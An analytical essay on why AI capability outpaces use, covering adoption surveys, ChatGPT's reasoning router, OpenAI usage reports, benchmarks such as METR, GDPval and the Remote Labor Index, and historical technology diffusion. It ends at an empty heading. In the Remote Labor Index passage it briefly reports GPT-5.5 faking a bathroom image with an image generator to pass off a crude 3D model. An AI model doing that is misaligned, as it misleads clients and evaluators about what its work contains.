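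Part of the explanation is an adoption overhang. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least a fifth of workers use generative AI in 80% of occupations and for 40% of job tasks, but that in most of these occupations and tasks fewer than half do. Some people use it for many more tasks than others who do similar work. If a product already helps one accountant with a task, the lack of a product probably isn't why another accountant doesn't use AI for the same task, though their clients and software may differ.

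Stanford's monitor lists a survey by Hartley and colleagues in which AI use at work recently fell, while Gallup and Bick's team both found it rising towards 50%. These surveys count anyone who uses AI for work at all, which gives a higher figure than counting only people who used it in the past week. The monitor also finds that nearly 90% of people who use generative AI use it every week, but only a quarter use it every day. Since 62% of adults use it, about 15% of adults use it daily.

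A smaller share of firms than of workers report using AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) uses Census Bureau data to put the share of US firms using AI at about 18% at the end of 2025. The Bureau changed its method in late 2025, so this figure isn't directly comparable with earlier ones. Under the old method, the share had grown by 68% in the year to September 2025.

A firm with three employees counts as much as one with 30,000 in the overall share, and small firms are much more common. *AI Use Is Surging At Big Companies While Smaller Businesses Hold Back* (Allwork.Space, August 2026) reported that 38.8% of the largest companies used AI, compared with 20.8% of the smallest. If these figures are comparable with the 18%, adoption has probably kept growing since the end of 2025, because even the smallest companies are now above it. Managers may also not know how much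 their staff use AI. In Epoch AI's poll of Americans who had used AI in the past week, 36% had used it for work, but only about 18% said their employer provided a chatbot.

It is therefore fair to say that people have been quick to try generative AI and to start using it every week, and that customer spending on it has grown fast. The hours people spend using it at work and the number of firms adopting it are growing steadily from a low base. None of these measures yet shows organisations rearranging their work around AI, which is the part of diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades.

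### Was demand waiting for a product?

The early sign-ups show that tens of millions of people wanted a free assistant about as good as ChatGPT as soon as they heard of one, but not how long they had been waiting. If OpenAI had finished the model the day before the launch, there would have been no overhang, and people would have signed up just as fast. Only the model's history can show how long the overhang lasted, and it suggests nine months at most.

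The sign-ups are better evidence of what had kept people from using earlier models. GPT-3 gained users far more slowly, even after OpenAI ended its waitlist. ChatGPT's model was better, but probably not by enough to explain the difference, so its price, presentation and publicity must have mattered a great deal. But BlenderBot's failure suggests that being free was not enough.

Growth since 2023 is much weaker evidence of pent-up demand, because OpenAI has replaced the model many times and someone who joined in 2026 may want things that no model could do in 2022.

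Most ChatGPT users also pay nothing, so the user numbers cannot show how many of them would stay if OpenAI charged. According to IT之家, Bloomberg reported in December 2026 that more than 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users were paying, counting both personal subscriptions and business accounts. That is about one in twelve, up from about one in fifteen in February.

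## Reasoning models in ChatGPT that few people selected

ChatGPT's user numbers more than tripled in the year to August 2025, but very few users tried its strongest models. OpenAI added its first reasoning model, o1-preview, to the menu for paying users in September 2024, and gave free users a smaller one, o3-mini, in January 2025. These models, which reason step by step without being prompted to, were much better at hard maths and programming. But users got GPT-4o, which answered at once, unless they selected a reasoning model.

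On 10 August 2025, three days after OpenAI released GPT-5, Altman posted that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%. Among subscribers to Plus, which costs $20 a month, it had risen from 7% to 24% (Dataconomy, *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power*, 2025). Willison (2025) remarked on how few people had used the old menu to upgrade from GPT-4o.

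In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor put the earlier share of users who used reasoning models at less than 1% and call it "frankly pretty depressing". Their figure matches Altman's for free users, so the share of all users may have been slightly higher. If one in fifteen daily users subscribed to Plus, and 7% of Plus subscribers and 1% of other users used a reasoning model, the total would be 1.4%.

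A daily share also doesn't show how many people used reasoning models occasionally. If 7% of Plus subscribers used them each day, the weekly share could be anywhere from 7%, if the same people used them every day, to 49%, if each person used them only one day a week. Altman's posts don't show where in that range the actual share was.

### What GPT-5's router changed

GPT-5 came with a router, software that sends messages that need reasoning to a model that reasons before answering, and the rest to a faster model. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that the idea of combining several models had been around since about 2018. So OpenAI could probably have built a router for GPT-4o and o1-preview in 2024, though not necessarily a good one.

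Within three days of the launch, daily use of reasoning had risen at least sevenfold among free users and more than threefold among Plus subscribers. People seldom change their habits that fast, so the new default probably accounts for much of the rise. But OpenAI had also changed the models, and a well-publicized launch attracts people who want to try the new model. Altman's figures also don't separate people who chose to use reasoning from those whose messages the router sent to a reasoning model.

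Usage limits also complicate the comparison. According to Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025), Altman gave the figures while responding to complaints that OpenAI had drastically cut how much Plus subscribers could use the chatbot. He was raising the limits on reasoning, and warned that this would require "capacity trade-offs", for example between ChatGPT and the API. To test the router cleanly, OpenAI would have had to let it choose among the old models for a random group of users, without changing anyone's limits.

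Many users disliked losing their choice of model. Within days OpenAI brought back GPT-4o and let people switch between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports. Altman still expected that "most users will want Auto".

### How OpenAI undid it

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. Their messages then went by default to GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats the change as a way to save money. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* puts more weight on speed. Reasoning models can take several minutes to answer, most users don't want to wait, and OpenAI had already added an "Answer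 now" button that cuts the reasoning short. Both explanations are plausible, since a reasoning answer costs OpenAI more and takes longer.

Paying users kept the router for longer. The table shows how the arrangements changed, mostly according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

| Date | Free and Go | Plus and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Automatic switching | Automatic switching |
| December 2025 | Fast model by default | No change |
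| March 2026 | Small reasoning model available from a menu | Automatic switching becomes an optional setting |
| August 2026 | "Think" button for harder questions | Slider for how much the model thinks |
| September 2026 | No change | Automatic switching removed |

Thirteen months after GPT-5's launch, people on all four plans again had to ask for reasoning themselves, though ChatGPT could still switch models for safety reasons. Altman's figures are from August 2025, so they don't show whether use fell again. The new controls are easier to understand than the old menu, because the label "Think" describes what the button does more clearly than the name "o3" describes a model.

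In October 2026 OpenAI addressed the wait with a design that lets GPT-6 begin its answer while it is still thinking or using tools, and add further findings as they come in.

### Was the gap in the product or in adoption?

This was an adoption overhang because the models could reason, ChatGPT offered them, and people didn't commonly use them. But the router, a change to the product, seems to have narrowed the gap without users having to learn anything. Teaching users when to select o3 would have narrowed it too.

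The boundary between product overhang and adoption overhang therefore depends partly on design. It seems fairest to draw it by how much a person would have had to know. To benefit from the old menu, someone had to know that o3 was better than GPT-4o at hard problems, recognise a hard problem, and remember to switch before sending it. Few people will do that for a tool they use casually, so most of the gap before August 2025 is better classed as a fault of the product. When someone sees a "Think" button and ignores it, that is closer to adoption overhang.

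Only some of the low use was product overhang, because reasoning isn't always worth the wait. Suppose a fast model answers a type of question correctly 90% of the time and a reasoning model 95%, and a wrong answer wastes ten minutes of the user's time. Reasoning then saves 5% of ten minutes, or 30 seconds, on average, so a user who has to wait two minutes for it loses time. If a wrong answer wastes five hours because the user builds a spreadsheet on it, reasoning saves 15 minutes on average for the same two-minute wait.

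Even when the router picked the model, 93% of free users did not use reasoning on a given day. Most of them were presumably asking things that a fast model could handle, although OpenAI was paying for the answers and may have set the router to use reasoning sparingly.

### OpenAI's sevenfold gap

In January 2026, six weeks after it took automatic reasoning away from free users, OpenAI published *Ending the Capability Overhang*. The paper compares heavy users with typical ones by counting the reasoning tokens that OpenAI's models produced for each person, which it calls "thinking capabilities". It covers only Plus subscribers, so that everyone in the comparison had the same automatic access to reasoning models and tools. This left out the free users affected by the earlier change.

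The subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as much reasoning as the median subscriber. The gap per message was almost threefold, so heavy users probably also sent more than twice as many messages. OpenAI employees averaged 15 times as much reasoning as the median subscriber in total, and more than five times as much per message.

The comparison with employees sets an average against a median, and a few very heavy users can pull an average far above the median. If reasoning use follows a log-normal distribution, a common pattern for quantities with a long tail of high values, a sevenfold gap between the 95th percentile and the median implies that the average subscriber uses about twice as much as the median one. OpenAI's employees would then use about seven and a half times as much as the average subscriber. That is still a large difference, but these are people who build AI for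 a living. (OpenAI considers its figure conservative, because it leaves out the API and Codex, which its engineers and researchers mainly use.)

OpenAI also compared more than 70 countries and found that subscribers in the leading ones used three times as much reasoning as those in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. OpenAI acknowledges a likely bias, since people who pay $20 a month where incomes are low may be unusually keen users. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how well Pakistanis in general use AI compared with, say, the Dutch.

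Among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise (the version for large organisations) at least monthly, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. This means 86% had used reasoning at least once, a much higher share than Altman's daily figures might suggest, though some of them may have used it only because the router chose it for them.

### Does more thinking mean more value?

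OpenAI notes that a model typically spends more effort on harder questions, so the sevenfold gap in reasoning tokens between the 95th percentile and the median may partly reflect differences in the work people do. A subscriber who asks for recipes will use few reasoning tokens even if she gets everything she could want from ChatGPT. An engineer on the same plan may use seven times as many because his work is harder. Almost any product also has heavy users, so some gap would remain even if everybody used ChatGPT perfectly. To measure how much of the gap is overhang, OpenAI would have to compare people who do similar work.

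OpenAI's definitions of the gap also vary. The January report is about how people use the tools. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), published a few days earlier, defines the overhang by the value that people and countries get from AI, and claims that power users "can produce more economically valuable work" because they use it more comprehensively. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme of partnerships with governments. His *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) describes a gap between those who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. Reasoning tokens can show that some people use ChatGPT more intensively than others, but they don't measure the value people get from it.

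The evidence linking heavier use to higher productivity is a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time. *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, an article on the German technology news site heise online, objects that such figures cannot establish that the heavier use is the cause, because people whose jobs suit AI will use more of its features and also save more time. The article adds that the 19% who never used data analysis may have no data to analyse, and that OpenAI cannot see how much people in each country use its competitors' models.

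heise online also points out that OpenAI itself would benefit most from increased use. It was not the only company making this argument. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had been making a similar case. This is a good reason to check the claim that users are the bottleneck, but it doesn't make the data wrong. The reasoning models are fairly good independent evidence of some unused ability, since OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to reveal that 93% of its Plus subscribers had ignored them on a typical day.

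Benedict Evans raises a different objection in an essay that Willison (2026) quotes. He calls OpenAI's talk of a capability gap "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit", meaning a product that clearly meets a widespread need. On this view, if hundreds of millions of people have a tool and most of them find little use for it, the fault lies with the tool, and OpenAI is describing a product overhang as though it were an adoption overhang. The router episode supports him up to a point, because changing the default got people to use reasoning models within days, after few had selected them during eleven months in the menu.

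Evans also sees OpenAI's move into advertising as a way to fund giving its best and most expensive models to the 90% or more of users who don't pay. This fits OpenAI's later decisions to extend advertising on the free plan to several more countries in the first half of 2026 and to give free users the "Think" button in August. If free users lacked reasoning because of its cost, training them in AI skills would not have solved the problem.

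### Newer figures for companies

OpenAI's more recent reports on this gap compare companies. In May 2026, OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* reported that firms at the 95th percentile had 3.5 times as much use per worker as the typical firm, up from twice as much a year earlier. Message volume explained only 36% of the difference. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, published in August, found that the top tenth of firms generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as the middle tenth in June, up from 2.6 times in January. The two reports use different groups and measures, so the 3.5 and 8.3 figures don't show a trend.

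The figures of 2.6 and 8.3 come from the same method, but the rise may have more to do with agents than with how well firms use AI. Codex produced 64% of these customers' output tokens in June, and agents use far more tokens than chatbots do. OpenAI concedes that a short response can be very valuable and a long one can add little. Vats and Golev's tests showed that the choice of harness also affects the number of tokens. OpenAI also selects the top tenth of firms afresh each month by token use, so the gap can widen without any one firm pulling steadily ahead.

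The gap remains large within industries, at 11.7-fold in information and technology and 5.3-fold in manufacturing, so differences in the kind of work probably don't explain all of it. But two manufacturers may still have quite different needs, particularly if only one writes its own software.

The share of people who use a feature is easier to interpret than a token count. Plugins connect ChatGPT to a company's own data and tools. In the top tenth of firms, 21% of weekly users used them, compared with 9% at typical firms and 95% at OpenAI. However, workers at typical firms may not have a choice, because administrators can restrict which plugins staff use.

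## Whether the unused capability is real: benchmarks against actual work

OpenAI attributes the gap to how people use its tools, while Evans blames the tools themselves. Sceptics argue that much of the apparent unused ability doesn't exist. In their view, models pass tests but are too unreliable for the work the tests are supposed to represent, and many of the missing products are missing because they wouldn't work.

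### Capability and reliability

A model that can do a task some of the time may not be reliable enough for a product, and an average score doesn't show which of its answers to trust. Suppose a model gets 80% on a test of sorting invoices. If it handles four kinds of invoice perfectly and always fails on the fifth, a product can send the fifth kind to a person. But if it fails at random, somebody has to check every invoice.

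In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds the problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people think it measures. AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. He also cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades, although apparently nobody has identified an ability at which radiologists beat AI.

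Tests with checkable answers are especially likely to make a model look more useful than it is. Their designers have to choose tasks with a clear right answer, so that a machine can mark them, and give the model the information it needs. In an office, working out what the client wants and which spreadsheet is current may be a large part of the job. The user also has to check the model's work, because there is no answer key.

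### METR's trials with experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR of how AI affected programmers working on their own projects. The trial covered 16 developers and 246 real jobs, such as fixing bugs and adding features. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. For each job, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

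The developers took 19% longer to finish jobs when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

Unreliable output was probably one cause. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, most of them reported making major changes to its code, and they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what it wrote. They also knew their projects so well that the AI had less to offer, and it lacked their unwritten knowledge of how things were done there. Becker and colleagues warn that they had too little data to be sure of any single cause. (The Copilot trial, which found a 56% saving, used a small new program that nobody had to know in advance.)

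In a preliminary test on some of the same projects, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a job right but left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. This work did not meet all the project's requirements, though a benchmark that only ran the code might have passed it.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In the table, a negative figure means the work went faster with AI.

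| Trial and group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some jobs for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. If developers held back a fifth of their work, measured in hours without AI, and AI would have cut the time for that fifth by 90%, a 4% saving on the rest would become 21% overall. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and people running several agents at once found it hard to say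 how long each job took.

The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools, but no equally good measurement has replaced it. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they remembered how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged their own speed. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers. Their individual gains had lasted until May 2026, but code review time and the number of bugs per developer had grown several times faster. These growth rates don't show whether the extra bugs cancelled the gains, since bugs may have been rare to begin with.

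### What GDPval's graders compared

The most favourable evidence on office work comes from OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations. A typical task is to produce a spreadsheet, report or set of slides, and takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by a model and a human expert and said which was better.

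*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval. Graders preferred its work to a human expert's in 50% of comparisons and called a tie in 21%. The score measures how often a grader thought the model's work was at least as good as one expert's attempt, not how often it was correct or ready to send. Patwardhan and colleagues asked further experts to rate GPT-5's work on tasks it had lost. These experts rated about half of it acceptable but weaker than the human's, and about 29% bad or worse, including 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis.

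Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model would save a professional who tries it once, checks the result, and does the whole job by hand if the model's work isn't good enough. The expected time is

*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*,

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* is the time to review its work, *w* is the share of tasks on which its work is good enough, and *H* is the time the job takes by hand. On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a *w* of 39%, so *T* is 4.5 + 109 + 246, or about 360 minutes.

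| Model | Win rate (*w*) | Speed-up if nobody checks | Speed-up with checking and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327-fold | 0.87-fold |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186-fold | 1.02-fold |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161-fold | 1.08-fold |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90-fold | 1.12-fold |

A professional using GPT-4o this way would have lost time. With GPT-5.2's scores and GPT-5's other figures, the speed-up would be 1.3-fold if only wins are good enough, or 1.75-fold if ties are too. Even with a model that never lost, the speed-up would be only about 3.6-fold if someone still spent 109 minutes checking each job. The formula understates the benefit by assuming that a weak draft saves no time, but it also leaves out the damage from any catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

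GDPval also leaves out some of the harder parts of office work. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, removing hints such as where to find the data in a file, GPT-5 did worse. Brand and Burnham compare GDPval with APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and law tasks in which the model must search through folders full of irrelevant files. The best score on APEX-Agents in February 2026 was 30%, although the tasks take experts only about two hours. However, its designers deliberately made the tasks hard for models, so the irrelevant files don't explain the whole difference in scores.

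### Freelance projects that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 projects that people had done for pay, mostly as freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. On average, a project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost $633. Three evaluators compare each AI result with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work.

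When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Across all agents, 46% of results were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. A common fault was a video far shorter than the client wanted, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

Scores then rose quickly. Claude Fable 5 had the best score in July 2026, which Clark (2026) put at 16.1% in *Import AI 464* and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives as 15.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

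Fable 5 still failed on five projects in six. The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 of computing per project. If every run had used the full amount, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. Most runs were meant to finish under the limit, so the real cost was lower, but a client would also have had to check about six results to find a good one.

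The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and its 3D model was crude and misshapen. An evaluator could detect this only by opening the 3D file in the right software, which AI agents still do badly.

### Naam's comparison of forecasts with company data

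In data from inside AI companies, models also perform less well than benchmarks suggest. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam used figures published by OpenAI and Google on how often AI succeeds at tasks their staff give it. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools.

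Naam compares these with time horizons that forecasters extrapolate from benchmark scores. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

Part of this gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR times generally skilled programmers, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist might do the same task up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates assume specialists and the full factor of ten applies, the gap shrinks to three- or fourfold. The tasks may also have become harder, since staff will probably give harder work to a model they trust more. Its success rate on tasks of a given length could then stall even as the model improves.

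Even so, these data are some evidence against the view that the main thing missing is a product. OpenAI's and Google's staff can build whatever harness they like and presumably know the models well. If they still can't get a model to do longer tasks reliably, an outside company with the same model probably can't either.

### Reasons to think some of the ability is there

The National's columnist takes METR's 19% slowdown as evidence that the bottleneck is increasingly organisational, because companies have to redesign their work before AI can help. That explanation fits METR's trial poorly, since the developers were working on public code in their own way and could ignore the AI whenever they liked.

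Lack of practice is a more plausible explanation, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. But Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those who had, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This is weak evidence because the group was small, and developers may need more than 50 hours to learn which tasks to give the AI.

There is better evidence that changes to the harness and prompt help. GPT-5 often failed on GDPval because of formatting faults, and over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt that told the model to convert its documents to images and check them before submitting. It did so in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, and graders preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. Brand and Burnham suspect that the first Remote Labor Index runs also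 understated the models' abilities, because they had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software. The newer runs had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it approved the work or the budget ran out.

A verification step can make an unreliable ability usable even if the model doesn't improve. Suppose a model does 80% of jobs correctly, and a check catches 90% of its mistakes without rejecting any good work. The product then delivers 82% of the jobs, nearly 98% of them correct, and passes the other 18% to a person. If the check catches only half the mistakes, about 11% of the delivered jobs are wrong. The more accurate check may be realistic for programs with good tests, but it isn't for the freelance projects. Even if the AI judge had accepted every good project from GPT-5.5, about two-thirds of the projects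 it accepted would have been bad.

### Telling a product gap from a model gap

The fixed-weights test can separate these explanations if researchers apply it to the real job instead of a benchmark and count the time people spend checking and correcting the model's output. If a new product makes the unchanged model good enough for the job, the gap was in the product, and if only new weights do, it was in the model, though sometimes the job will need both.

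GDPval allows a rough version of this comparison. The better prompt raised GPT-5's score by 5 points, while moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 raised it by at least 11, although OpenAI may have changed more than the model. On the Remote Labor Index, the same GPT-5 completed about two projects in one harness and four in another. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code with the same additions, and Fable 5 scored 7.5 points higher. That is more than half of the total rise since the benchmark's launch, though Fable 5 also had three times the budget because its tokens cost more. On both benchmarks the model seems to have mattered more than the product, but neither tested a product designed for one particular job.

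METR could run a cleaner test by randomly assigning programmers' tasks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a current model, running in either the early-2025 version of Cursor or a current harness. Nobody would have to work without AI, so fewer developers should refuse to take part or hold back their best tasks. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better in the current harness than in the old Cursor, then programmers in early 2025 were held back partly by the lack of a better product.

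## How long earlier technologies waited for a usable product

The table covers three inventions that took years to reach ordinary users. Historians can ask whether the original version of each would have worked in the later product, which METR could test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If it would not have worked, the invention still had to improve, and only part of the wait was for a product. The last column gives a rough estimate of how long the wait lasted once the invention was good enough for that product.

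| Invention | Product | Total wait | Wait once the invention was good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessor, 1971 | VisiCalc, 1979 | 8 years | 1 to 2 years |
| Laser, 1960 | Checkout scanner, 1974 | 14 years | Up to 13.5 years |
| Laser, 1960 | Compact disc player, 1982 | 22 years | Up to 12 years |
| World Wide Web, proposed 1989 | Mosaic browser, 1993 | 4 years | 2 to 3 years |

### Chips, lasers and the web

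Intel released its first microprocessor, the 4004, in 1971 and had designed it for a desktop calculator. It handled four bits of data at a time, too few for a practical personal computer, so hobbyists had to wait for the eight-bit chips of the mid-1970s. Apple began selling the Apple II in 1977. VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program that recalculated a whole budget when the user changed one figure, followed in 1979. Accountants had long done this on paper, so the need was already known. VisiCalc ran on the Apple II's original processor, but it needed more memory than the cheapest models had, and most buyers also wanted the disk drive that Apple introduced in 1978. Product overhang therefore accounts for a year or two of the eight years between the 4004 and VisiCalc.

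The spreadsheet VisiCalc gave businesses a reason to buy a personal computer, but it was only one of several causes of the boom in sales. Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007), in *Creating Growth in New Markets*, date the first commercial personal computers to 1974 and the take-off in sales to 1982, when sales rose 291% to more than 3 million. They describe earlier sales as only a few thousand a year, but their growth figure implies about 770,000 in 1981. IBM entered the market that year, and by 1982 prices had fallen by an average of 20% a year since 1974, or more than 80% in total.

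Theodore Maiman's laser of May 1960 produced short pulses from a ruby crystal, but a checkout scanner needs a steady beam, which the helium-neon laser provided by the end of that year. The bar code's inventors had already patented it in 1952. But a scanner is useless to a shop until most of its goods carry a code, and American grocers and manufacturers didn't agree on a standard one until 1973. A supermarket in Ohio scanned its first product, a packet of chewing gum, in June 1974. The shop also needed a computer to look up each price, and in the early 1960s that would have cost far more than the cashiers' time it saved. A better-designed scanner would have made little difference without a standard code and cheap computing.

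The compact disc player needed a laser small and cheap enough for home use. Semiconductor lasers first ran continuously at room temperature in 1970, so for the first ten of the 22 years no suitable laser existed. Philips and Sony also needed affordable chips to turn digital data back into sound and correct errors caused by scratches. Bayus and colleagues date the player's American launch to 1983 and the take-off in its sales to 1985, the shortest gap between launch and take-off among the 30 products they studied.

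The web comes closest to a product overhang. Tim Berners-Lee proposed it in March 1989 at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, and had a working browser and server by the end of 1990. But his browser ran only on NeXT computers, which few people owned. In 1993 the University of Illinois released Mosaic, a browser that was easy to install and showed pictures within the text. By the end of that year it ran on Windows and Macintosh machines. Mosaic added an instruction for displaying images but otherwise used the web's addresses, links and page format largely unchanged.

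Even the web needed more than a good browser. At the start of 1993 there were only about fifty web servers, so a perfect browser in 1991 would have had very little to show. In April 1993 CERN also waived its rights to the web software, which removed a legal worry for anyone who wanted to build on it. Mosaic could then spread quickly, partly because the computers, modems and telephone lines were already in place, according to Second Thoughts.

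### The tractor and the horse

Cherny prefers to compare AI to the tractor. He told Platformer that John Froelich invented the tractor in Iowa in the 1890s, but tractors did not outnumber horses on American farms until the 1960s, about 70 years later. He thinks AI is going through the same process "on a speed run".

His date for the crossover is too late. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, report that by 1960 American farms had more than 4.5 million tractors and fewer than 3 million horses and mules. The crossover therefore came less than 68 years after Froelich built his machine in 1892, and even earlier if we count only horses.

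Comparing the number of tractors with the number of animals also understates how much work tractors had taken over, because one tractor replaced several animals. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that tractors supplied 11% of the pulling power on American farms in 1920, 40% in 1930, 65% in 1940 and 97% in 1960. Their share passed half in about 1934, long before tractors outnumbered the animals.

The starting date is just as uncertain. White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* dates the first commercial petrol tractors to 1902. These weighed 10 tons or more. They and the lighter models that followed could plough but were unsuitable for weeding between rows of growing corn or cotton, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses. International Harvester solved this with the Farmall, a light tractor with high ground clearance, on general sale from 1925. The table shows the tractor's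 wait in years for different choices of dates. The first two end dates are interpolated from Olmstead and Rhode's figures.

| Starting point | Half of farm pulling power (about 1934) | Half of farms own one (about 1951) | More tractors than horses and mules (before 1960) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Froelich's machine, 1892 | 42 | 59 | Under 68 |
| First commercial sales, 1902 | 32 | 49 | Under 58 |
| Farmall, 1925 | 9 | 26 | Under 35 |

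For corn farmers, the years before the Farmall were mostly a wait for a usable machine. Cotton farmers with one mule waited longer, and White dates the start of the tractor's spread in the South to a smaller, cheaper model that International Harvester began selling in 1934. Cherny also mentions the lack of a usable machine, along with the price of early tractors and the training they required.

Economists disagree about why adoption was still slow after that. Southeast AgNet's *From Horsepower to Tractor Power* (2026) stresses farmers' reluctance to take on debt. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that the delay can be explained without any such obstacle. In their model, farmers switched when tractors became more profitable than horses. This happened partly because tractors kept improving, but mainly because rising wages made horses, which need a lot of labour,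 more expensive to use. If they are right, many of the farmers who waited would not have gained by switching sooner, and the tractor's slow spread is weak evidence of an adoption overhang.

Olmstead and Rhode treat the switch from horses to tractors as a problem of replacing equipment. A farmer with healthy horses could keep them for some jobs and use a tractor for others, and in 1940 about four in five farms with a tractor still had horses or mules. Some farmers also expanded. In a 1916 Illinois study, about a third of the owners who found their tractors profitable had enlarged the area they farmed, by about 120 acres on average. Much of the benefit may have come from this kind of reorganisation, which a count of tractors doesn't measure.

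### Electric motors and the factory

The economic historian Paul David made the same point about factories in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, and factories could soon buy electric motors. But motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and they took roughly another two decades to provide half.

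Many early buyers used one large electric motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. This saved some fuel but left the factory as it was. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put them in lighter, single-storey buildings. Few owners wanted to scrap a sound building to do this. Electricity also became cheaper over the forty years, so failure to use what was already affordable explains only part of the delay.

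In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb call such changes by users "co-invention". They cite a study of American hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Hospitals in places with many health IT workers eventually cut their costs, while those without such workers nearby still had substantially higher costs and little benefit six years after adoption. Both groups had bought the technology, so the product alone doesn't explain the difference.

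Co-invention makes product and adoption overhangs hard to separate. An owner who redesigns a factory around motors is doing product development for a single customer. If a supplier later sells a standard version of that design, the product includes work that each user previously had to do.

Who adopts first depends on benefits as well as costs. Agrawal and colleagues re-examine data on internet use at 86,879 American business establishments in 2000. Advanced applications that required expertise were more common in large cities, where experts were easier to find. Email and web browsing were somewhat more common in smaller places, where businesses had more to gain from cheap communication with the outside world.

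### What larger samples show

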